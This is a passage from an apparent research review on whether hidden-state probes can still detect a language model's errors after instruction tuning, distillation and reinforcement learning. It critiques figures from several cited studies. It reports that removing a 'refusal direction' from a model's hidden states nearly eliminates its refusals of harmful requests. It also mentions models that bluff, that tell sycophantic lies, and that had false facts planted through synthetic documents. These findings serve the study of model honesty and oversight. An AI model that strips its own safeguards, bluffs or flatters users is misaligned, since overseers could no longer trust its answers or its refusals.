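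The samples for each question all answer that same question, so a probe that only detected hard topics would give them similar scores, and using it to choose between them would gain nothing. The result means the probe must respond to something about the answers themselves, and on these questions it can't simply score the model's most common answer highest.

But a random choice among the replies is too weak a baseline. If the 29 replies naming Caerleon had identical wording up to that point, they would all have the same hidden state there, and so the same score. A probe that scored answers at random would then choose Blaenavon half the time, not once in thirty. Replies do vary in wording, so the true baseline lies between these two rates, but Orgad and colleagues don't report the success rate of a random choice among different answers. On Winobias, which has two options, the probe chose correctly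 on 54 per cent of the consistently incorrect questions for Mistral's instruct version, which may be little better than chance. The figure was 65 to 70 per cent for the other three checkpoints.

The experiment also can't test whether the probe detects unanimous errors. Each method has to choose a right answer from 30 samples, so every method scores zero on a question when all 30 are wrong. The team could have used the same samples and probe to score the unanimous questions separately, as Wang did for company accounts, but they report no such test.

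### Transfer between tasks

A probe learns from examples of errors on particular tasks, but a deployed chat model handles many others. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the probes had little advantage over the best logit-based score on the same data. The results are therefore weak evidence that hidden states mark errors in one general way.

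Their scoring even favours transfer, because they replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value. A probe that scored 0.3 on a new task therefore counted as 0.7. This detects whether the hidden states differ at all along the probe's direction, but a developer without labels for the new task wouldn't know whether to reverse the scores.

Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, namely among the three datasets of facts recalled from memory and among the tasks that call for common sense. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, later found a similar pattern in five instruct models on nine datasets of facts, logic and maths. Kale first trained a probe to predict correctness from hidden states after the answer, then trained a second predictor to estimate that probe's output before the model answered. This second predictor remained useful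 on an unseen dataset from the same domain but did substantially worse across domains, such as from facts to maths.

How well a probe transfers between tasks also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained correctness probes on one of three datasets, tested them on the others, and compared their accuracy with always guessing the more common label. For Llama, the probes' advantage over that baseline fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points when they were moved to a new dataset. For Gemma and Qwen, the moved probes did worse than the baseline on average. The paper suggests a link to a stage of Llama 3's training that targets factuality and refusals. Other developers don't describe such a stage, but three models are too few to establish the link.

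Tuning may also make it harder for probes to transfer to kinds of falsehood they weren't trained on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in the chat versions of three Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth were near chance at detecting sycophantic lies (false statements made to please the user). They did somewhat better in the base versions. So a high score on trivia is little assurance that a probe will catch a tuned model's errors in, say, legal or medical advice. A developer would need to train the probe on labelled errors from the same kind of work, and also test it on questions from that work where the model's sampled answers all agree.

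### Applying a base-trained probe to the tuned checkpoint

Training a new probe on each checkpoint shows how much information about errors its hidden states contain, but not whether tuning changed how that information is represented. Applying the base checkpoint's probe unchanged to the tuned version would test that, and would spare developers from labelling new answers after every round of tuning. We found no study that does this with a probe trained on a base model's own right and wrong answers to factual questions.

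The closest case is *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which used a sparse autoencoder trained only on a base Gemma model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks hidden states down into many separate features. One feature tended to be active when the model wrote incorrect code. As an error detector, this feature had an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.821 on the base version and 0.772 on the instruct version. The paper presents this as evidence that detection stays reliable.

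The error rates make that doubtful. The base model passed 29.9 per cent of the programming tasks and the instruct model 38.4 per cent. If the feature's test data had the same mix, a detector that flagged every program as wrong would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824 on the base version, and an F1 of 0.762 on the instruct version. The feature was thus about as good as flagging everything, both before and after tuning.

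Correctness probes can keep working through long stretches of pre-training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints of OLMo 3 and applied them to later ones. With one design, a probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the last checkpoint. With another, AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so whether a probe keeps working depends on its design as well as on the model. These results may not carry over to preference tuning, which, unlike continued pre-training, changes the training objective.

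Probes trained on a base model often carry over to its tuned versions with little loss when they detect something other than the correctness of the model's own answers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found this for true and false statements supplied by the researchers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) found it for harmful requests in four model families. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the tuned versions, yet the AUROC never fell by more than 0.015, and on one set of prompts it rose by as much as 0.053. Both properties belong to text that the model reads, which stays the same when the checkpoint changes, whereas the model's own errors change with the checkpoint.

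Results after reinforcement learning are less uniform. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe for information given in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on a coding reward. With a probe refitted at each checkpoint, the score fell only to 0.792, so part of the larger drop came from using an old probe on later checkpoints.

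A probe can also rank examples well after tuning but misclassify many of them. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a probe on base models to detect whether a problem's answer could be derived, with scores above zero meaning it could, and then applied the probe to checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In ten runs where the model learned to bluff, the probe's AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but its average score on underivable problems had risen above zero, to between 2 and 13. At the original cut-off, it would have classified many of these problems as derivable. A developer who reuses a correctness probe after tuning would need some newly labelled answers to reset the cut-off, even if the ranking held.

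## Whether post-training changes the internal direction for truth

A probe can keep working after tuning if tuning changes a model's outputs more than the hidden states the probe uses. The next-token probabilities come from the last layer, but many probes use a layer near the middle. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital, and a middle layer favours Canberra over Sydney equally strongly before and after tuning. If the later layers give Canberra a probability of 73 per cent before tuning and 98 per cent after, ten samples from the tuned model will usually agree, although the probe's input has not changed.

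In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues measured how much tuning changes the internal signal that separates true statements from false ones. They compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with the developers' instruct versions and with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) checkpoint of each, made by other teams. The instruct versions weren't trained from these SFT checkpoints, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

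### The truthfulness direction

The statements are short and unambiguous, such as "The city of Kozhikode is in India" and its false counterpart, which puts Kozhikode in the United States. For each statement, the team took the hidden state h at the last token, from layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. The *truthfulness direction* t is the difference between two averages:

t = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

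They classified a new statement by computing 1 / (1 + exp(−h · t)), the earlier probe formula with t in place of the fitted weights.

The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Du and colleagues found high cosine similarity between the truthfulness directions of the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama.

Cosine similarity between probe directions only partly predicts whether a probe will transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, it explained 56 per cent of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between subject areas. A version that gave more weight to directions along which the hidden states vary explained 98 per cent. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than a hundred, so two probe directions can differ in ways that hardly affect the probes' scores.

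Tsatsos found something similar when he applied probes for harmful requests from base models to distilled ones, which were fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning. The old probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation between the classes, more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the direction's rotation alone.

### Accuracy of the base direction after tuning

A more direct test is to apply the base model's direction to the tuned model. Du and colleagues computed each direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. Each cell shows the percentage of statements classified correctly, first with the tuned model's own direction and then with the base model's.

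| Test statements | Llama SFT | Llama instruct | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 / 85.3 | 94.7 / 95.9 | 95.9 / 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 98.5 / 98.9 | 95.2 / 98.9 | 84.1 / 88.8 |
| Inventors | 92.0 / 93.1 | 88.7 / 92.2 | 87.9 / 90.2 |
| Animals | 96.0 / 95.6 | 98.8 / 96.5 | 99.1 / 98.9 |
| Chemical elements | 94.9 / 97.0 | 96.2 / 95.1 | 79.9 / 84.2 |
| Science facts | 77.6 / 77.7 | 82.5 / 80.9 | 76.1 / 76.3 |

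The base model's direction was more accurate than the tuned model's own in 12 of the 18 comparisons and never more than 2.3 points worse. This can happen because each direction is a difference between averages, which is not chosen to maximise accuracy, and is always tested on a new topic. On average, the base direction was also more accurate on the instruct models' hidden states than on those of the base models (93 against 90 per cent for Llama, and 89 against 86 per cent for Mistral).

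The team left the Mistral SFT checkpoint out of this test because its performance on these statements was no better than chance, so the evidence on supervised fine-tuning comes only from Llama. They don't make clear whether the model or the probe performed at chance. If it was the probe, the omitted result would count against their conclusion.

Another of their experiments helps explain why the base direction transfers. They copied single hidden states from a model processing a true statement into a model processing a false one, and checked whether the answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying from the base model into a tuned one almost always worked, but copying the other way often failed. The tuned models could still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed new ones that the base model could not use.

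The wording of the statements is unlikely to explain such results entirely. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared earlier truth probes on Llama-2 with classifiers given only the text. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the text classifier scored 50 per cent on negated Spanish translations, while the probes scored 96 and 99 per cent. But when trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y", the probes scored 7 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent on the 70-billion one. The score of 7 per cent means that the probe had mostly learned something other than truth, which reversed when the comparison did.

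### Steering with the direction

A probe can succeed by using a signal that the model itself ignores. To test whether the truthfulness direction affects the model's judgement, Du and colleagues added t to the hidden states, or subtracted it, while the model judged a statement. For false statements, they measured the effect as

effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model became certain the false statements were true. A matching formula covers true statements.

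In the instruct version of Llama, steering with the model's own truth direction had effects of 0.62 to 0.88, and steering with the base model's direction had effects of 0.66 to 0.90. Across all the tuned models that were steered, the effects of the two directions never differed by more than 0.04. In one example, the instruct model gave "FALSE" a probability of 1.00 for "The city of Paris is in China". Adding either direction made it answer "TRUE" with a probability of 0.94.

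The direction t may partly represent the answer the model is about to give rather than the truth of the statement. According to the main text, the team computed t from prompts with four solved examples, each ending in "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the last hidden state would also help produce the next "TRUE" or "FALSE". According to the appendix, however, they used no examples.

A difference in prompts could matter, because *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness made the directions for factual recall almost perpendicular to those found without it. Other prompt changes have less effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), probes trained on bare statements still had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 on two models when the text was in chat format.

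### The refusal direction

Du and colleagues used the same method to find a *refusal direction*, the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions. In Llama, the base model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity with those of both tuned versions. The instruct model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states cut this to 1 per cent, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95 per cent. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the instruct model's own direction cut refusals from 98 per cent to 0, while removing the base model's direction cut them to 87 per cent.

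In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, removing the base direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 per cent, nearly as far as the 4 per cent reached with the tuned model's own direction. The base direction was less effective at inducing refusals of harmless requests, producing 27 per cent against 68 per cent with the tuned model's direction. The team report that the base direction failed in this model too, but the figures for harmful requests do not support that.

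The low similarity in Llama may also be partly due to the method. The researchers chose the best token position separately for each checkpoint (the fourth from the end for the base model and the last for the instruct model) and used different prompt templates. Tsatsos gave both versions of the same Llama model identical raw text, averaged over the same eight tokens, and found a rotation of at most 35 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. Tuning may therefore change how a model responds to a harmful request more than how it represents the harm.

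### Evidence from the preference-tuning stage

Du and colleagues had no checkpoint from immediately after preference tuning. Their Llama SFT model is the Tulu-3 checkpoint from just before DPO. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors in this model series rose from about 62 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The entropy of the first answer token fell from 2.82 to 2.15 during DPO. The SFT results therefore can't show whether the truthfulness direction survives DPO, the stage where these errors increased most.

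*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) comes closer to answering this question, using truth probes on OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after each post-training stage. Post-training lowered the probes' error at every number of training labels tested, in both the 7B and 32B models. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO roughly halved the embedding distance between answers in the 7B Instruct version. So in this model, answers became more alike while truth became easier to detect from the hidden states. The probes' error indicates how much information about truth the hidden states contain, but not whether the direction for truth stayed the same.

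*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for a property other than truth, whether a model represents a prompt as a test, across Olmo checkpoints that led to the Think version. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. DPO therefore barely changed this direction. But in the 7B Think model, supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the variety in sampled answers, so the result may not hold in models where DPO removes most of it.

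Tuning can also change how the direction for truth relates to directions for other properties. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examined how models judge claims from people of higher or lower status. The direction for status stayed fairly similar to the base model's (cosine 0.69 to 0.76). In the base model, the status direction pointed partly away from "false" (cosine −0.24), but this relationship disappeared after supervised fine-tuning.

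A similar shift may be why probes trained on other kinds of truth are worse at detecting sycophantic lies after tuning. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, these probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 on the 70B chat version and 0.59 on the 8B chat version.

### Entropy neurons and the narrowing of outputs

If the truthfulness direction changes so little, something else must make the outputs more uniform. One candidate is a small set of *entropy neurons* in the last layer, which adjust a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. Before computing logits, the model rescales its final hidden state to a standard size. An entropy neuron adds to the hidden state along directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. The rescaling then shrinks the rest of the hidden state, so the logits move closer together.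 If two candidate tokens have logits of 10 and 8, halving them to 5 and 4 lowers the first token's probability from 88 to 73 per cent.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three neurons that regulate confidence in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the model's output by more than 3 per cent but changed its prediction loss by only 0.1 per cent. If tuning weakened such neurons, a model could become more confident while its middle layers stayed the same.

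Du and colleagues identified ten entropy neurons in each checkpoint by selecting neurons with large output weights and little direct effect on the differences between logits. In each of five pairs of base and tuned models, eight to ten of these neurons were the same in both models, with very similar weight statistics. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the change in confidence.

That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports, and the cause of the narrowing is still unknown. A neuron with unchanged output weights can still become less active after tuning if its input from earlier layers changes, and the researchers didn't measure its activity or the effect of removing it. They also didn't examine *token frequency neurons*, a second type described in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), which shift probability towards or away from tokens that are common in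 general.

### Given statements and the model's own answers

Detecting whether someone else's statement is true is different from detecting whether the model's own answer is correct. A model that has learned where Kozhikode is can represent a statement placing it in the United States as false. But when the model gives a wrong answer itself, it may represent that answer as true.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) includes the question of whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. GPT-3 answered that it can help, which is a common misconception. If a model has learned this misconception from its training text, its hidden states may group the claim with true statements both before and after tuning. Even if tuning left the truthfulness direction unchanged, a probe based on that direction would then rate the answer as true, however often the model repeated it.

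In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained a Llama 70B model on synthetic documents that asserted false facts, then applied standard truth probes. The planted facts resembled genuine knowledge, and the model represented the original, correct facts as false. Probes trained to find planted facts still identified all but the most plausible ones. Some errors may therefore leave a trace in the hidden states that a standard truth probe misses.

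Studies of models' own answers support the same conclusion. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on statements the model had not generated and tested them on the model's own answers. The probes seemed to track the model's beliefs, which were not always correct. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), an earlier study of two models, found that most disagreements between a probe and the model's output arose when at least one of them was uncertain. Disagreements in which both were confident were rare, but a probe can catch a confidently repeated error only through such a disagreement.

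*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested steering along truth directions on factual questions by measuring how much it raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. Steering along directions learned from particular subject areas helped most when the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and had almost no effect when it favoured the wrong one.

A correctness probe can use more than this direction, because it learns from the model's own right and wrong answers and can use any difference between them. This may be why Tan and colleagues' probes still detected many repeated errors. The hidden states may also indicate the right answer when the model fails to give it. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about things named only once in its training text. The 7B model answered correctly 54 per cent of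 the time, while a classifier trained on its hidden states did so 76 per cent of the time.

Part of that gap reflects how Ye and colleagues scored the model and the classifier. The model's figure averages one greedy answer and ten random samples, while the classifier makes a single best choice. They also compared checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but only on their outputs, so the study can't show whether tuning widened or narrowed the gap between what the hidden states contain and what the model answers.

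## Conflicting probe results on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them largely by distillation (fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning) or by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so results from these models apply to preference tuning only by analogy. They are still relevant because, if training can damage a model's internal signal of correctness, probes might fail along with methods that compare sampled answers.

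Two teams probed the same model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and reached opposite conclusions about this in 2025. DeepSeek made the model by fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on reasoning from its larger model R1.

### Probing before the model answers

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. They began with the calibration of sampled agreement on TriviaQA, drawing ten answers per question and treating the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. They scored it by *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

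ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Zero is perfect.

| Reasoning model | Training | ECE of original model | ECE of reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | reinforcement learning alone | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | supervised fine-tuning alone | 0.110 | 0.183 |
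| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | supervised fine-tuning alone | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Agreement became a worse guide to accuracy in the three models with only one kind of training, though only slightly in the last.

The team then tested whether the hidden states still contained the information about errors that the samples had lost. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and tested it on a random 20 per cent of the questions. The table shows the percentage of the probe's predictions that were right, next to the percentage of questions that the models answered correctly. Each cell gives the figure for the original model, then the figure for the reasoning model.

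| Reasoning model | Training | Probe accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | both | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | both | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | reinforcement learning alone | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | reinforcement learning alone | 53.9 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | supervised fine-tuning alone | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

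Yao and colleagues conclude from the drops in probe accuracy that training by one method alone destroys the hidden states' information about uncertainty, so that no probe could recover it.

The table can't support that, because nine of its ten probe scores equal the models' answer accuracies to the last digit. Nine exact matches would be very unlikely even if the probes predicted "right" every time. Their accuracy would then be the share of right answers in a random fifth of the 17,944 questions, which would typically differ from the share in the whole set by about half a percentage point. The most likely explanation is that the answer accuracies were copied into the probe table by mistake.

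The numbers would not show that the signal was lost, even if they were genuine. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered 84.5 per cent of the questions wrongly, so a probe that always predicted "wrong" would have scored 84.5, not 15.5. The same guess would have scored 65.6 for DeepMath-Zero and 52.8 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. When a trained classifier does much worse than a constant guess, it suggests a fault in the training or scoring, whatever the hidden states contain.

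Some errors would also be hard to predict from the end of the question, where Yao and colleagues probed the model, because they develop while the model writes. Of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs on TriviaQA, the team found that 14.7 per cent repeated the same flawed line of thought, sometimes until the model ran out of space without answering. In another 4.3 per cent, the final answer contradicted the reasoning.

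### Probing answers reached during reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" or "alternatively", and tries again. The team split each chain of thought at such words, so that every piece ended in an intermediate answer, and used another language model to mark each answer right or wrong. They trained probes on the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece, after the model had written the answer. Many of the selected probes were linear.

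They tested five distilled models and QwQ-32B, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning. The questions came from three sets of maths problems (GSM8K, the harder MATH, and AIME, a competition for strong school students) and from KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the ECE, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
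|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

A probe trained on earlier AIME papers scored 0.80 on the 2025 paper, with an ECE of 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues summarise their probes as reaching an AUROC above 0.7 and an ECE below 0.1 when tested on the kind of problem they were trained on. The AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic is an exception, and ECE was above 0.1 in three of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, reaching 0.14. Probes on the distilled models' hidden states still distinguish right intermediate answers from wrong ones well on maths and less well on logic.

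The probes ranked answers to new maths problems fairly well, but their probabilities were very inaccurate on AIME. Between 71 and 77 per cent of the training answers on GSM8K and MATH were right, while the AIME probe's precision and recall imply that only about 12 per cent of the AIME test answers were right. A probe trained on mostly right answers will be overconfident on such a test set even if it ranks the answers well.

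The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker because it comes from one model, QwQ-32B. Its GSM8K probe labelled nearly every answer as correct, and a probe trained on MATH scored only 0.55 on GSM8K. The appendix also gives identical scores on the training distribution for five models, so the gains and losses it reports for transfer are unreliable.

The team compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. The chat model's probe was much worse, both at ranking answers and in calibration, and they suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens a model's ability to check itself. The comparison has other possible explanations:

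- **Training data.** The chat model supplied one hidden state per problem, so at most about 1,000. The reasoning model supplied 6,259.
- **Token position.** The chat model's hidden state came from the last token of its whole output. Orgad and colleagues found that this position can be much less informative than the answer itself.
- **Text.** A long chain of thought contains checks and expressions of doubt, which a probe can use even if the model's own judgement of correctness is no better.

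The chat model is also not the one DeepSeek started from. The comparison therefore shows only that a probe found more of the signal in this setting, not that distillation improved the signal.

### How far the two results conflict

Yao and colleagues report that probes do worse on R1-Distill-Llama-8B than on the base model, while Zhang and colleagues report that they do better than on the chat model. The reported loss is probably an error in a table, so there may be no conflict to explain. Even if a corrected experiment found that probes at the end of a trivia question got worse after distillation, probes on maths answers could still work well, because the studies differ in several ways.

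The most important is token position, because a probe at the end of the question can only estimate the model's chance of success. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time. A probe that knows exactly which half a question belongs to has an AUROC of

0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

The first term covers pairs in which the right answer is to an easy question and the wrong one is to a hard question, and the second covers ties. A probe that sees the finished answer has no such ceiling. Long reasoning could lower the ceiling by making the outcome depend more on chance steps in the reasoning. The AUROC of a probe read at the end of the question would then fall without any damage to the hidden states. The ceiling almost disappears on questions where all the sampled answers agree.

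Zhang and colleagues tested positions before an intermediate answer, using R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. The probe's accuracy peaked at 79 per cent, and was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. They take this as evidence that the model encodes correctness before it has formulated the answer. But about 70 per cent of the test answers were right, judging by the probe's precision and recall, so until late in the piece the probe was no more accurate than always predicting "right". Most pieces also follow earlier attempts at the same problem, so the hidden state can reflect answers the model has already written, which is not possible when probing at the end of the question.

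Question difficulty can account for much of what an early probe detects. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions that already accounted for question difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

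The choice of metric alone could produce conflicting results. On AIME, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an accuracy of 85 per cent, below the 88 per cent from always predicting "wrong", yet its AUROC was 0.80. It ranked answers well but put the cut-off in the wrong place. Comparing probe accuracy before and after training confuses ranking ability with cut-off placement, especially when training changes how often the model is right.

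The tasks also differ. A wrong step in a calculation may leave visible contradictions in the text, while a misremembered fact usually doesn't. This difference doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, because a later experiment found that probes on reasoning models can detect errors on trivia in at least some placements.

### Probes on trivia after the reasoning

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, probed Qwen3-14B, one of the models whose sampled agreement became less calibrated in the table above. Their probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the final answer, after the reasoning had ended. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on four datasets, with 1,000 questions each and ten samples per question. The last column gives the ECE of the confidence the model stated in words.

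| Test questions | Right answers | Probe AUROC | Probe ECE | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.948 | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.913 | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.826 | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.661 |

A probe on Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning reached about 0.92 on TriviaQA. So a reasoning model's output can be badly calibrated on factual questions while its hidden states still contain a strong signal. Xi and colleagues didn't probe the base checkpoint in this comparison, so post-training could have weakened the signal, but it clearly didn't destroy it.

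Most of that signal reflects which questions the model can answer. When the team compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral, no better than ranking answers by how often they appeared among the samples. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 samples gave Qwen 77.8 per cent on TriviaQA, against 77.1 for a majority vote, although 87.9 per cent of the questions had at least one right sample. This weakness matters less when all the samples for a question agree, because there is no other answer to choose and the task is to compare different questions.

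The researchers also grouped the TriviaQA questions by how far the probe's average score differed from the agreement between samples. On 23 of the 1,000 questions, the probe's score was far lower. For these questions, agreement averaged 0.85, the probe's score averaged 0.47, and accuracy was 0.64. The probe's scores were therefore correctly lower than agreement, but too low. These are some of the questions on which agreement is most misleading, but there are few of them, and the samples were not unanimous on all of them.

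On another 134 questions, the probe scored 0.84 and agreement scored 0.39, while accuracy was 0.77. Some of the probe's advantage evidently comes from a poor measure of agreement, because the grouping split right answers that were worded differently. If all the right answers to each question had been in one group, agreement averaged over the samples would have been at least 0.77², or 0.59.

Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions. They asked Qwen3-14B each of 1,502 multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When it chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave an average probability of 0.67 that the answer was right, so a cut-off of 0.5 wouldn't flag these errors. But these errors may still have scored lower than average. Versions of the model that the team fine-tuned were right on 84 per cent of the questions,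 and if the original was about as accurate, the well-calibrated probe must have given its answers an average score above 0.8. The 0.67 average doesn't show whether the probe ranks these errors below right answers that are equally stable, which would take an AUROC to measure.

### Reasoning itself makes wrong answers more alike

A reasoning model also differs from its predecessor in how it produces an answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, separated this from training by using Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a chain of thought from the same weights. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem at temperature 0.6 and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

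C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number of those that give answer a. If four of six wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47.

Turning on reasoning raised C in all ten combinations of dataset and model size, with a median rise of 0.13. On MATH, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so the remaining errors might have been on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes produced at least two wrong answers, and C still rose in all nine combinations with enough data.

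So sampled answers can become more alike without any change to the weights. Yao and colleagues' "original" model for Qwen3-32B is the same model with reasoning switched off, so that pair can't be used to tell what training did to the hidden states. In the other pairs, a change in agreement could come from the training, the longer reasoning, or both.

Changing the reasoning mode can even reverse the meaning of an output score. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability was a sign of a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on. Althoubi also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model. This result is not evidence against probes on unanimous questions, because weighting cannot change a unanimous vote.

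Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, come closer to combining a probe with unanimity. Their probe reads the hidden state before and after a model asks a question about its own partial solution to a maths problem, and predicts the share of continuations that will end in the right answer. They used it to decide when to interrupt the model, and sorted the interrupted problems by how many of five samples agreed. When they interrupted almost every MATH problem, 63 of the 1,147 cases where all five agreed were wrong, or 5 per cent. When they interrupted only if the probe and a separate model that grades reasoning steps both gave low scores, 28 of 163 were wrong, or 17 per cent. A useful detector would produce a higher error rate like this, but the selective version also covered other datasets and relied partly on the grading model. Qwen3's reasoning mode was off in most of these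 runs too.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would run Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same TriviaQA and MATH questions. Researchers would train separate probes at three positions (the end of the question, just before the final answer, and just after it), using equal numbers of labelled examples, and report AUROC. To test the effect of reinforcement learning alone, they could repeat this with Qwen2.5-7B and DeepMath-Zero.

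If distillation damages the signal, AUROC should fall at every position, at least on trivia. If long reasoning only makes the outcome harder to predict in advance, AUROC should fall at the end of the question but not after the answer. If the apparent loss comes from the metric, AUROC should hold steady while accuracy moves with the share of correct answers.

The result would be easier to interpret if both checkpoints processed the same written answers. The errors would then be identical, so a difference between the probes could not come from one model making more obvious mistakes. Sampling each question ten times, whether its answer was right or wrong, would also show whether any remaining signal extends to questions where all the samples agree.

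## Probes against sampling on whole question sets, and what else could explain the gap

Three teams have scored probes and sampling-based detectors on the same questions. Sampling did better in the oldest comparison, from 2024, but probes did better in the two later ones, which used only tuned checkpoints. No team reports a separate AUROC for unanimous questions, though one of the later comparisons allows a rough estimate. In the other, the design of the test forced the sampling scores towards 0.5.

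### Semantic entropy probes

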